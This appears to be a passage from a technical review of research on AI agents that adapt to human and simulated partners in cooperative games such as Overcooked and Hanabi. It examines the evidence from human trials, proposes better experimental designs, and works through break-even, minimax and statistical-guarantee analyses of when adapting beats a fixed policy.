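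Better use of beliefs did not make up for weak planning. In the ring-shaped kitchen, TALENTS, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to identify its partner's strategy, scored 1.5 to 4 times as high as BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o. All the partners were simulated. The list of skills was fixed by hand, so an unexpected action could prompt the agent to replan but not to add a skill to the list.

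## Do people do better with an agent that adapts to them?

In recent trials, people have generally scored higher with agents designed to adapt than with the alternatives. These results do not yet show that adaptation caused the higher scores, because the agents also differed in how they were trained and how well they played the cooking game. An agent that plays well with everyone can outscore a weaker one without learning anything about the person. To detect adaptation, researchers have to have each person play several games with the same agent and track the score from one game to the next.

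### Eight rounds with CooT

Wang and colleagues tested CooT, the transformer that reads a record of up to five past games, with 36 people in Coordination Ring. Each person played 32 rounds of about 40 seconds, eight in a row with each of four agents. The agents came in random order, and participants could tell them apart only by colour.

The three rival agents were the hidden-reward agent, the maximum-entropy agent and the clone that copies good players using only the current state. The maximum-entropy agent had trained with a population of partners that earned a bonus for varied behaviour. The table also shows how each agent had scored with simulated partners in the same kitchen.

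| Agent | Score with people | Score with simulated partners | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | People who named it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 38.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum-entropy agent | 53.0 | 40.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Clone | 51.0 | 26.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-reward agent | 40.5 | 41.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The simulated scores were a poor guide to the human ones. The hidden-reward agent came first with simulated partners and last with people.

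This design could detect adaptation. From the sixth round on, CooT's record holds five games with the current person, and with simulated partners its score in this kitchen rose noticeably within ten games. But the published human scores are averages over all eight rounds, so they don't show whether CooT's 10.5-point lead over the maximum-entropy agent came from steady improvement or was already there in the first round, when the record was empty.

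The size of the lead is also hard to judge because the reported margins, ±9.5 for CooT and ±5.1 for the maximum-entropy agent, come with no explanation of what they measure. If they are standard deviations across people, the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but if they are standard errors, the lead is only about as large as its uncertainty.

Participants also commented on each agent, and Wang and colleagues sorted the 144 comments with a language model and checked the results by hand. Nine people explicitly described CooT as adapting, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. But three people described the clone that way, though it has no memory and cannot have learned anything about them. One wrote, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." These participants may have noticed their own improvement and credited it to the agent.

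### Twenty minutes with a skill-based agent

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, tested another agent in which a manager chooses skills for a controller. During training, the agent receives a bonus in each state $s$:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{s^+\in\mathcal P}\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(\phi(s),\phi(s^+))/\tau}}{\sum_{s'\in\mathcal P\cup\mathcal N}e^{\,\text{sim}(\phi(s),\phi(s'))/\tau}}$$

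$\mathcal P$ contains states from other stretches of play with the same skill, typically with different partners, and $\mathcal N$ contains states from play with other skills. $\phi$ is a learned summary of a state, $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two summaries are, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. The bonus is high when a skill produces similar play with different partners and differs recognizably from the other skills. The agent therefore has to adapt to a particular person mainly through the manager's choice of skill.

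The researchers recruited 25 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 19 who finished. Each had one 20-minute session with this agent and one with HiPT, an earlier agent with the same two-level structure, in random order.

| Kitchen | HiPT | Partner-aware agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80.0 | 118.2 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.4 | 198.2 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | 46.0 | 60.0 | 30% |
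| Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 62.5 | 56% |
| Forced Coordination | 20.0 | 35.0 | 75% |

The gains in the last column are calculated from the published scores, although Ahmad and colleagues report a range of 22% to 47% in their text. The scores are also too low for 20 minutes in one kitchen. In Cramped Room, 118 points is about six soups, while the same agent earned 150 points with a clone of human players in an episode of 400 steps. At the speed of the researchers' demonstration games, that episode would take just over a minute. Each score therefore probably comes from a much shorter game within the session.

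Twenty minutes with one agent might be long enough for adaptation to show, but it can't be seen in totals for each kitchen. Both agents have a recurrent memory and can change skills during play. The trial is evidence that the partner-aware agent is the better partner, but not that it learns more about the person. Ahmad and colleagues report no ratings.

### One game with each agent

The largest of the recent Overcooked trials, by Zhang and colleagues, had 73 participants recruited through Prolific. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kitchen, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, to play one 200-step game with each of six agents. Their own agent had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, and Jha and colleagues' agent had trained by self-play in varied kitchens. The other four were PACE, the Fictitious Co-Play agent, and two agents trained with other kinds of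 partner population.

Zhang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had. After each game, participants rated statements such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions." They rated this agent the most adaptable, and less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the others.

A single short game mostly measures how well an agent plays with a stranger. The design also gave PACE little chance to learn about a partner from recent games, which is its main strength. The adaptability rating has a similar problem, because after one game a participant can hardly tell an agent that has adjusted to them from one whose habits happen to suit them.

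There is separate evidence that Zhang and colleagues' agent adapts within a game. They paired it with simulated partners from an early, middle or late stage of training and compared its actions in the same kitchen state:

$$I(s)=\frac13\sum_{z}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)$ is the agent's average action probabilities in state $s$ with partners from stage $z$, and $\bar\pi$ is the average over the three stages. The measure is zero if the partner's stage doesn't affect the agent's actions. In all five standard kitchens, it was clearly higher than with randomly shuffled stage labels. In one scene, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled and could be expected to add another. With a weaker partner, it tended to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would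 start cooking.

When the agent played with people, the skill level that the researchers read from its memory loosely matched participants' reported Overcooked experience. The agent may therefore adjust to a person within 200 steps, but the trial cannot show how many points this adds.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) has the same limitation. Its 30 participants played one game with each of three agents in each of three kitchens. Because they never played with the same agent twice in the same kitchen, a change in score could come from either the kitchen or learning.

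### Why the learning curve matters

Suppose one agent scores 60 with a person in each of eight rounds, while another starts at 40 and gains 5 points a round. The first agent has the higher average (60 versus 57.5), but the second is ahead from the sixth round on and finishes at 75. The second is probably the better choice for people who will work with an agent for months.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) reported such curves in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, which demonstrates software for online experiments. Participants from Mechanical Turk played 20 episodes in Cramped Room with the same partner. After exclusions, 18 human pairs and 23 human-agent pairs remained. The human pairs improved steadily, while the human-agent pairs' scores did not change significantly.

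The agent was a fixed self-play policy, so the study provides no direct evidence about adaptive agents. McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the flat curve to the agent's ability to do most of the work alone, which would hide any improvement by the person. The deliveries support this explanation, since people delivered a growing share of the soups over the 20 episodes while the total stayed about the same.

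This can't be the whole explanation, because the human-AI teams had room to improve. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups an episode, far more than those teams did, although people may be unable to match the agent's speed. The agent also could not change its habits to suit the person, so the person had to do all the adjusting, whereas either player can adjust in a human pair.

Other differences between the groups could explain the result. Both members of a human pair are beginners getting used to the controls, so part of the pair's improvement may have nothing to do with coordination. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately. Pay may have mattered too, since participants earned 3 cents a dish, up to $1.50. A team that delivered five dishes an episode would have reached the limit after ten episodes and had no further financial reason to improve. McDonald and Gonzalez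 present the study as a proof of concept, not a test of a psychological theory.

The missing comparison is with an adaptive agent in the same setting. The trial by Biswas and colleagues comes closest. In it, success rose more steeply over five episodes with the NestRL agent than with PACE. Participants had first played a practice episode and two rounds with rule-based agents, so they had already learned much of the game before the comparison began. The difference in slope is therefore the best evidence so far that learning during play helps teams of people and agents. It doesn't show how much of the learning was the agent's, because people may find it easier to learn to work with a partner that takes the lead.

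### When people prefer the agent that scores no better

A high score does not guarantee that people will like working with an agent. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

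People's scores with the other-play agent and SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it understood them better. The researchers had expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it. Three people scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had earned 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

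Experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than beginners did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when they cannot interpret their partner's moves. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding only because they had given up trying to coordinate with it.

Later work confirms that scores and ratings are only weakly correlated. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of Hanabi agents with 241 people. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of its teamwork was 0.35. Excluding an agent that played at random lowered it to 0.20, which means that the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. People in this study rated some learned agents, including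 ones trained by off-belief learning, above the rule-based ones, so the 2021 result does not reflect a general dislike of learned agents.

CooT's trial shows a similar split. Teams with the clone scored about 10 points more than teams with the hidden-reward agent, but people rated the clone lower on both collaboration and adaptivity.

A trial therefore needs to measure both, and a single question about preference measures people's experience only crudely. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on how much the pair feels like a team. The researchers validated them on 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

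### How far the results generalise

Most of these trials used versions of Overcooked. CooT's trial and the CoGrid study each used a single kitchen, and Zhang and colleagues used two. The participants were mostly volunteers or online workers who played for under an hour. In CooT's trial, 27 of the 36 were men, and only seven had played the commercial game. The results may not extend to a nurse or warehouse worker who shares a job with a robot for months, and who has more time to learn its habits and more reason to care about its mistakes.

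CooT's simulated training partners had fixed preferences. People's preferences may change, and their behaviour also changes as they get better at the game. An agent could mistake a beginner's first attempts for a preference and keep accommodating it after the person starts playing differently. CooT reduces this risk by dropping old games from its record after five rounds.

People also learn as they play, which complicates the results. In the 2021 Hanabi trial, scores rose from the first set of games to the second (p = .009). People played the second set with a different agent, so the rise can't be due to the agents learning about them. Random ordering spreads this improvement evenly across agents on average, so their overall scores can be compared fairly. Within a run of games with one agent, however, changes in score still combine the person's learning with the agent's.

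### Keeping, erasing and swapping the memory

A better trial would keep the agent the same and change only its memory of the partner. CooT suits this well because its memory is a record of past games, separate from its weights. After eight rounds with one person, the experimenter could start the next round with any of these records:

- **Intact:** the last five games with this person.
- **Erased:** an empty record, as at a first meeting.
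- **Swapped:** five games that the same agent played with someone else at the same stage of their session.

If $J$ is the average score under each condition, the total benefit of the record splits into two parts:

$$J_{\text{intact}}-J_{\text{erased}}=(J_{\text{intact}}-J_{\text{swapped}})+(J_{\text{swapped}}-J_{\text{erased}})$$

Suppose the scores are 60 with the person's intact record, 52 with someone else's record and 48 with the record erased. The intact record adds 12 points. Eight come from knowing this person, and the other four from knowing how people in general play in this kitchen. If the score with someone else's record were 44 instead, the agent would do worse with the wrong person's record than with none.

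Each person would play several test rounds in random order, without being told about the changes. The agent would begin every test round from a saved record, so one round would not affect the next. After each round, people would also rate how adaptive the agent seemed. The ratings for the erased condition would show how often people see adaptation to their past games when there is none.

The test rounds alone would probably exaggerate the benefit of memory. After eight rounds, the person has also adapted to the agent, and suddenly erasing its memory disrupts habits that both have formed. Someone who played with a forgetful agent from the start might have learned to work around it. The trial therefore also needs two groups of new participants who play a whole session with the same agent. In one group the agent keeps its record, and in the other the experimenter erases it before every round.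 Both groups start with an empty record, so their first-round scores should be about equal. Any later gap in scores shows what the memory adds once people have had a chance to compensate.

The choice of kitchen also matters. If the agent can do most of the work alone, as in the CoGrid study, the results may look the same in every condition. The version of Coordination Ring with several recipes would be better because the right action there depends on what the partner is cooking.

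A recurrent agent's memory may hold information about the kitchen as well as the partner, so erasing it mid-game could remove both. The experimenter should change the memory only between games, and only for agents that carry it from one game to the next.

The number of participants depends on how much scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points between two conditions at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

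$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/m}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

people, where each person plays $m$ test rounds in each condition and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one person's score from round to round. If $\sigma$ is 20 points, the value of one soup, then detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 63 people with four rounds per condition and about 250 with only one. The formula assumes that the benefit is the same for everyone, so a real trial would probably need more.

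## When is adapting worth more than a fixed policy?

An adaptive agent often loses points while it learns about its partner, and it may not win them back. A small game shows what determines whether it does.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the ego agent in the left-right game has a third option. Matching the partner earns 10 points, mismatching earns nothing, and a safe action earns 6 whatever the partner does. An adaptive agent spends two rounds probing, averaging 5 points in each, and from then on matches its partner with probability $q$. Over $n$ rounds, it earns $10+10q(n-2)$ on average, while always playing safe earns $6n$. Adapting is therefore ahead if $q$ is above 0.6 and

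$$n>2+\frac{2}{10q-6}$$

With $q=0.9$, the adaptive agent is ahead from the third round, when it has 19 points to the fixed policy's 18. With $q=0.65$, the totals are level at 36 after six rounds, and the adaptive agent is ahead from the seventh. With $q=0.6$ or less, it never gets ahead, because even after probing it earns no more per round than the safe action does.

A fixed policy can also follow a popular convention. If 70% of people go left, always going left averages 7 points a round. An adaptive agent with $q=0.9$ doesn't get ahead until the fifth round, when it leads by 37 points to 35. These totals are averages over everyone the agent might meet. With a partner who goes right, the fixed policy earns nothing, however long the game lasts.

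The same reasoning works for other games. If the agent probes for $k$ rounds, loses $c$ points in each compared with the fixed policy, and gains $g$ points in every later round, adapting wins when

$$n>k\left(1+\frac{c}{g}\right)$$

The gain $g$ is small when one response suits nearly every partner. If the safe action scored 9 points instead of 6, an agent that matched its partner 90% of the time would gain nothing by adapting.

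The gain from adapting also depends on how quickly the agent can tell partners apart. Suppose half of partners usually play left and half usually play right, and each makes their usual move with probability 0.9. An agent that watches two moves and follows the majority, guessing if they differ, will match its partner 82% of the time. If partners make their usual move with probability only 0.7, the match rate drops to 58%, which is too low to beat the safe action. Watching five moves raises it to 63%, but adapting then beats the safe action only from the 20th round.

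Larger penalties for a mismatch delay the break-even point further. If a mismatch loses 20 points, each probing round averages −5, and an agent with $q=0.9$ averages 7 points a round afterwards. Its total score overtakes that of the safe action in the 25th round instead of the third.

Most of the loss from learning disappears if the agent can see its partner's choice regardless of its own action, because it can then bet on the popular convention while it learns. It does no worse than the fixed bet and is ahead from the third round whenever $q$ is above 0.7.

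### When the trouble is unfamiliar situations

The calculation assumes that low scores come from mismatched conventions. Gessler and colleagues use a simple game to show that they can also come from limited experience in training. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb that Bob can see. Even-numbered bulbs always mean a cat and odd-numbered ones a dog, whichever button she presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Agents trained by self-play still failed with strangers, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone, without needing to know anything about his partner.

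In the original Overcooked, too, self-play agents did better with strangers when they practised from more varied starting states, with the same total amount of training. The table shows the three kitchens that had a large gap under ordinary training.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary training | Gap to self-play | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap to self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
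| Counter Circuit | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |

In the other two kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents already scored within 2 points of their self-play scores when paired with strangers.

Much of the apparent miscoordination therefore came from agents being in unfamiliar states. In Forced Coordination, the remaining gap is worth less than half a soup, so learning these partners' conventions could add little. The gaps in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring are larger, so learning conventions could help more there. Part of the gap in Coordination Ring may reflect differences in skill, because varied starts also raised the average self-play score there from 214 to 269, and some agents found faster routines that scored around 300 points.

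All these partners were self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds. A small gap between them does not mean that a fixed policy would do equally well with people, who differ in more ways.

### Kitchens where no fixed policy is enough

Gessler and colleagues designed the OvercookedV2 layouts so that experience of more states would not be enough. In each one, only one cook can see the current recipe. There are three kinds of layout, each with a simple and a harder version:

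- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe to the other.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, and the cooks learn only whether each delivery was correct.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback on deliveries, so one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other uses.

A fixed policy could solve the first kind by always using the button, but the second requires a code that the cooks establish during play. Suppose the recipe switches at random between two dishes after each delivery, and the informed cook signals the current dish by placing one of two items on a counter. A stranger with a fixed reading of the signals is right half the time. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the stranger averages zero, the same as delivering nothing. A cook who learns the code from the result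 of the first delivery can earn 20 points for each one after that, so adapting is ahead from the second delivery and averages 80 points over five.

The table shows average cross-play scores for the four training methods that the researchers tried.

| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
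| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the two protocol layouts, self-play agents earned 145 and 194 points when paired with themselves, but no method averaged much more than one successful delivery with unfamiliar partners, and most did worse than an agent that stood still. In the simple Demo Cook layout, varying the starting states more than tripled the cross-play score, so unfamiliar states were a large part of the problem there.

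The size of the gap alone can mislead. In the simple Demo Cook layout, Fictitious Co-Play had a smaller gap than any other method, but only because its agents did badly with everyone, averaging 22 points with themselves and 1 with each other.

These results establish that some tasks require adaptation, but not that current agents can adapt. The networks had recurrent layers, so they could in principle have learned a partner's code during an episode, and the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained with partners who used different codes. Gessler and colleagues note that this population was fairly small. Jing and colleagues later tested transformers in the same game and found almost no improvement during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents a newer method, but tests it in OvercookedV2 only on the simple Demo Cook layout and leaves the others to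 future work.

### Explicit partner models under controlled conditions

Many comparisons between methods are hard to interpret because some agents had more training or better-tuned settings. The benchmark study in *JaxAHT* (September 2026) controls for both. Competing methods had the same budget of training steps. For each method and task, the researchers usually tried 140 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best with validation partners, which were separate from both the training partners and the final test partners. The final results cover five runs of each method.

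One part of the study compares three ego agents, each trained with two partner populations. LIAM and MeLIBA learn an explicit summary of the partner, while the third agent learns from the task reward alone using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One partner population came from Fictitious Co-Play and the other from CoMeDi, a method meant to produce partners that follow incompatible conventions but still try to cooperate when the conventions get mixed.

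| Task | Result of explicit partner modelling |
|---|---|
| Overcooked (Cramped Room and Coordination Ring) | MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO. LIAM beat PPO in Cramped Room. |
| Level-based foraging (two grid sizes) | All three agents did about equally well. |
| Mini Hanabi (three colours and three ranks) | LIAM and MeLIBA did markedly worse than PPO. |

All three agents had recurrent networks of the same design, so the PPO agent could also adapt to its partner. The experiment therefore tests whether an explicit partner model helps an agent that already has memory, and does not compare adapting with a fixed policy.

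The researchers attribute the pattern to partners' roles. Overcooked partners may specialise in jobs like carrying onions or delivering dishes, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to the next. The researchers suspect that a network has trouble representing such different responses without a separate summary of the partner. In foraging and Hanabi, an ordinary memory may learn all the agent needs. In that case, an additional training objective adds no useful information and may interfere with learning to score points.

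The researchers cite Mon-Williams and colleagues, whose recurrent agents learned about their partners' skills from the task reward alone. But that experiment used Overcooked, the one game in which explicit models did help. Perhaps the agents learned something about their partners there, but not enough to make explicit models redundant. Hanabi also fits the explanation poorly, because its players have no fixed roles, yet the right response to a hint can depend heavily on the partner's conventions. The study covered only three games, so other differences between them could account for the results.

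The benefit of adapting in Cramped Room probably depends on the partners. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play there, but they paired similar self-play agents with one another. *JaxAHT*'s test partners include hand-written role specialists and clones of human players.

Training may also produce an agent that adapts too little. Ni and colleagues argue that one compromise strategy is easier to learn than several distinct strategies and a memory for selecting among them, so training can end with the compromise even if adapting would bring more reward.

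*JaxAHT* also compares ways of producing training partners, and no method was best on every task. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play did better than expected, given that several of the other methods were designed to correct its weaknesses. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled the amount of computation less strictly.

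### What uncertain best responses do to the scores

The *JaxAHT* scores are relative to an estimated best response to each partner. Some agents beat these estimates, even though the researchers had also tried each partner with the best responses to the other partners. The researchers raised those estimates to the best return they had seen, but the true maximum may be higher.

Underestimating the best-response score for a partner makes every agent look closer to perfect with that partner, and it can also change how the agents rank. Suppose a best response would earn 100 points with each of two partners, but the estimate for the second partner is only 50.

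| Agent | Points with first partner | Points with second partner | True average score | Estimated average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Y | 75 | 20 | 0.475 | 0.575 |

Y is the better agent on this measure, but X appears to be ahead because the low estimate gives the second partner twice the weight it should have. This kind of error is less likely to explain the large differences in Overcooked and Hanabi than small differences elsewhere. A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many points perfect adaptation would add, since that depends on the true best responses.

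### How little an agent may need to know

Even when partners behave differently, the agent may not need to know how. A driver has to know which side of the road other people use, but not where they are going. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, turn this idea into a definition. Two partners are strategically equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both:

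$$\pi_p\sim\pi_p'\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{BR}(\pi_p)=\text{BR}(\pi_p')$$

Here BR is the set of all best responses. To play optimally, the agent only needs to know which class of equivalent partners it has met.

In one round of the left-right game with a safe action, suppose the partner goes left with probability $x$. Going left is best if $x$ is above 0.6, going right is best if it is below 0.4, and the safe action is best in between. Apart from ties at the boundaries, partners fall into three classes, so the agent does not need a precise estimate of $x$. Similarly, in the onion-and-plate round, fetching the plate is best only if the partner fetches an onion more than 60% of the time. A cook who fetches onions half the time calls for the same action as type B, who fetches them 30% of the time, so mistaking one for the other did not reduce the payoff in the earlier example.

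Lauffer and colleagues compute the classes by working backwards from the last step of a task and merging partners who call for the same actions and lead to the same return. They applied the method to short versions of Overcooked, lasting from 7 to 11 steps:

| Task | Number of classes | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 1 | Nothing in advance |
| Schelling, where one useful square has room for one cook | 2 | Who takes the square first |
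| Locked In, where an onion must enter the pot one step after a tomato | 2 | Who brings which ingredient |
| Locked In, with the partner hidden from view | 6 | Who brings which ingredient, and at which of three times |

Although Coordination Ring has only a single class, the agent still has to watch where the other cook is going and respond. But it can do so from the current state of the kitchen, without learning what kind of person the cook is, so a fixed policy is enough. Lauffer and colleagues argue that knowledge of the partner matters only when both players must choose at the same moment between incompatible plans. They suggest that Fictitious Co-Play succeeds with people because such moments are rare in the original Overcooked. Hiding the partner makes these moments more common, because neither cook can wait to see what the other does.

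This seems to conflict with the 71-point gap that remained in Coordination Ring after Gessler and colleagues varied the starting states. But Lauffer and colleagues analysed a version with a different task, in which the cooks only had to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot within 11 steps. Training may also fail to find a policy that works with everyone, even where one exists.

The analysis considers only partners who play a best response to somebody or, in Schelling and Coordination Ring, follow an equilibrium. A person who blocks the corridor or forgets the tomato may require a response that none of the classes includes. Two partners also belong to different classes even if using the wrong best response would lower the score by only a hundredth of a point, so a designer needs the gain $g$ from the break-even calculation as well as the number of classes.

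### A safe default until the evidence is strong

An agent can combine a fixed policy with adaptation by starting with a default that works tolerably with everyone and switching when another response would do better on average under its posterior.

With the earlier partner, who keeps to their usual side 70% of the time, an agent that always commits to a side after two probing rounds matches the partner 58% of the time and never catches up with an agent that always plays safe. An agent that commits only if the partner's two moves agree, and otherwise plays safe, does better. When the moves agree, the posterior probability that they show the partner's usual side is 0.84 and the chance of a match is 64%, which makes committing worthwhile. Including the cases in which it plays safe, this agent averages 6.22 points a round after probing and overtakes the always-safe agent in the 12th round. If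 it can watch the partner while playing safe, it is ahead from the third round.

The payoffs determine how strong the belief must be. If $b$ is the posterior for the more likely side, the agent will match with probability $0.3+0.4b$, so it should commit only when

$$10\,(0.3+0.4b)>6,\qquad\text{or}\quad b>0.75$$

If a mismatch lost 20 points, the agent would need to match 87% of the time to justify committing. It can match this partner at most 70% of the time, so it should keep to the default however sure it is.

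Another option is to blend policies gradually. *RecBayes* (2025) describes an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues that weights each best response by the posterior for the corresponding combination of team and task:

$$\pi_e(a\mid H^t)=\sum_k\Pr(k\mid H^t)\,\pi_k^{\text{BR}}(a\mid H^t)$$

Mixing responses in proportion to the posterior avoids sudden switches, but the mixture is not necessarily safe, even if each response is good against one type of partner. If the agent's posterior is 0.6 that its partner always plays left and 0.4 that its partner always plays right, it goes left 60% of the time and matches in 52% of rounds. It earns 5.2 points on average, while the safe action would earn 6.

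Both approaches depend on the posterior, so the agent should also return to the default if the partner's actions fail a test of whether the partner is the type the agent believes it to be.

Most tasks have no ready-made safe action, so the designer has to train a default. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train a policy for the worst possible mix of partners:

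$$\max_{\pi_e}\;\min_{\beta}\;\sum_k\beta_k\,J(\pi_e,\pi_k)$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the share of training that the agent spends with partner $k$. Training alternates between improving the policy and shifting the mix towards the partners with whom the policy scores worst. An exact solution has the highest possible worst-case return over the training partners. In one round of the left-right game with a safe action, this solution is to play safe.

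The guarantee weakens for new partners. If a new partner's action probabilities always differ from those of some training partner by less than $\epsilon$ in total, the worst-case return drops by at most

$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon\,T^2\,r_{\max}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. In the left-right game, a shift of one percentage point in a partner's choice between left and right makes the total difference 0.02. Over ten rounds, the bound then allows a loss of about 10 points out of 100. Over 100 rounds, it allows a loss of 1,000 points, which is everything the team could earn, so it guarantees nothing.

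Villin and colleagues tested the worst-case method in two cooking layouts with partners it had not trained with. Its average return was 195.7, compared with 151.4 for an agent that trained equally often with every partner combination. With the worst partner, the worst-case method scored 66.0 and the equally trained agent scored 33.6. The worst-case method also had the higher average with the training partners (266.9 against 209.7), although equal training is supposed to maximise that average. The equally trained agent had evidently not reached its optimum, so part of the worst-case method's advantage came from more effective training rather than from caution.

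A default trained for the worst case can also be too pessimistic. In a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the researchers could compute everything exactly, the worst partner always defects, so the resulting agent mostly defected too and never learned how to respond to a partner who cooperates. Minimising the largest regret, the shortfall from a best response, avoided much of this. It cut the largest regret with the training partners from 9.00 points to 3.79, but slightly lowered the worst-case return.

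### Statistical guarantees from recorded play

A designer may also want to limit a particular kind of harm, such as collisions, before letting an agent work with anyone. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, adapt a framework in which the user specifies unacceptable behaviour and how often the algorithm may fail to rule it out. The designer supplies recorded games, several candidate policies for the ego agent, a list of partner types, and a score $g$ for desirable behaviour with a minimum value $d$. The algorithm then works as follows:

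1. Split the recordings into two parts. Use the first to estimate the rules of the task and choose the listed type that best fits each partner.
2. Use the second part to estimate the average value of $g$ under each candidate. This involves giving more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would take more often than the policy that produced the recording.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for each candidate, allowing for the number of candidates.
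4. Discard every candidate whose bound is below $d$. Return the remaining one with the highest estimated return, or report "No Solution" if none remains.

For one requirement, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a policy with }\mathbb{E}[g]<d\big)\le\delta$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$, and the probability is over the recordings that happen to be collected. The guarantee covers the average over episodes, so a policy that meets a limit on average collisions can still crash in a particular game. It does not promise that the algorithm will find a policy, or that the policy it returns has the highest return. Nor does it mean that at least 95% of the returned policies are acceptable when $\delta=0.05$. If the algorithm found a solution in only 10% of cases, up to half of those solutions could be unacceptable without violating the guarantee.

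Weighting the recorded actions keeps the estimates correct on average even if the list of types is incomplete or the type model is otherwise wrong. The type model makes the estimates less noisy. The weighting requires knowing the action probabilities of the policies that produced the recordings. The partners must also behave as they did in the recordings, and their action probabilities in each state must not depend on which policy the ego agent follows. This assumption fails if a person adjusts to the new agent.

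The guarantee also depends on the confidence bound. One version uses an empirical Bernstein inequality, which is valid for a finite number of recordings. The other uses Student's t-distribution, which needs less data but assumes the estimates are approximately normal, so its guarantee is approximate.

Zorzi and colleagues compared their method with one that chose the candidate policy with the highest estimated return. In a small coordination game, the simpler method chose an unacceptable policy 10% to 25% of the time, while theirs never did. In a two-player version of Blackjack, their method needed at least 5,000 recorded episodes before it began to return policies, though the t-distribution version occasionally chose a bad policy with very few episodes. In level-based foraging, where the requirement was a minimum average return, their method needed about 5,000 episodes to return policies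 consistently. With 10,000, the t-distribution version found an acceptable policy about 75% of the time.

All the partners were simulated, and each kept a fixed policy. The method chooses a policy before deployment, and the researchers leave adapting it during play to future work. It would also be hard to use with one person, because recording 5,000 one-minute games would take more than 80 hours and the person would have to play the same way throughout.
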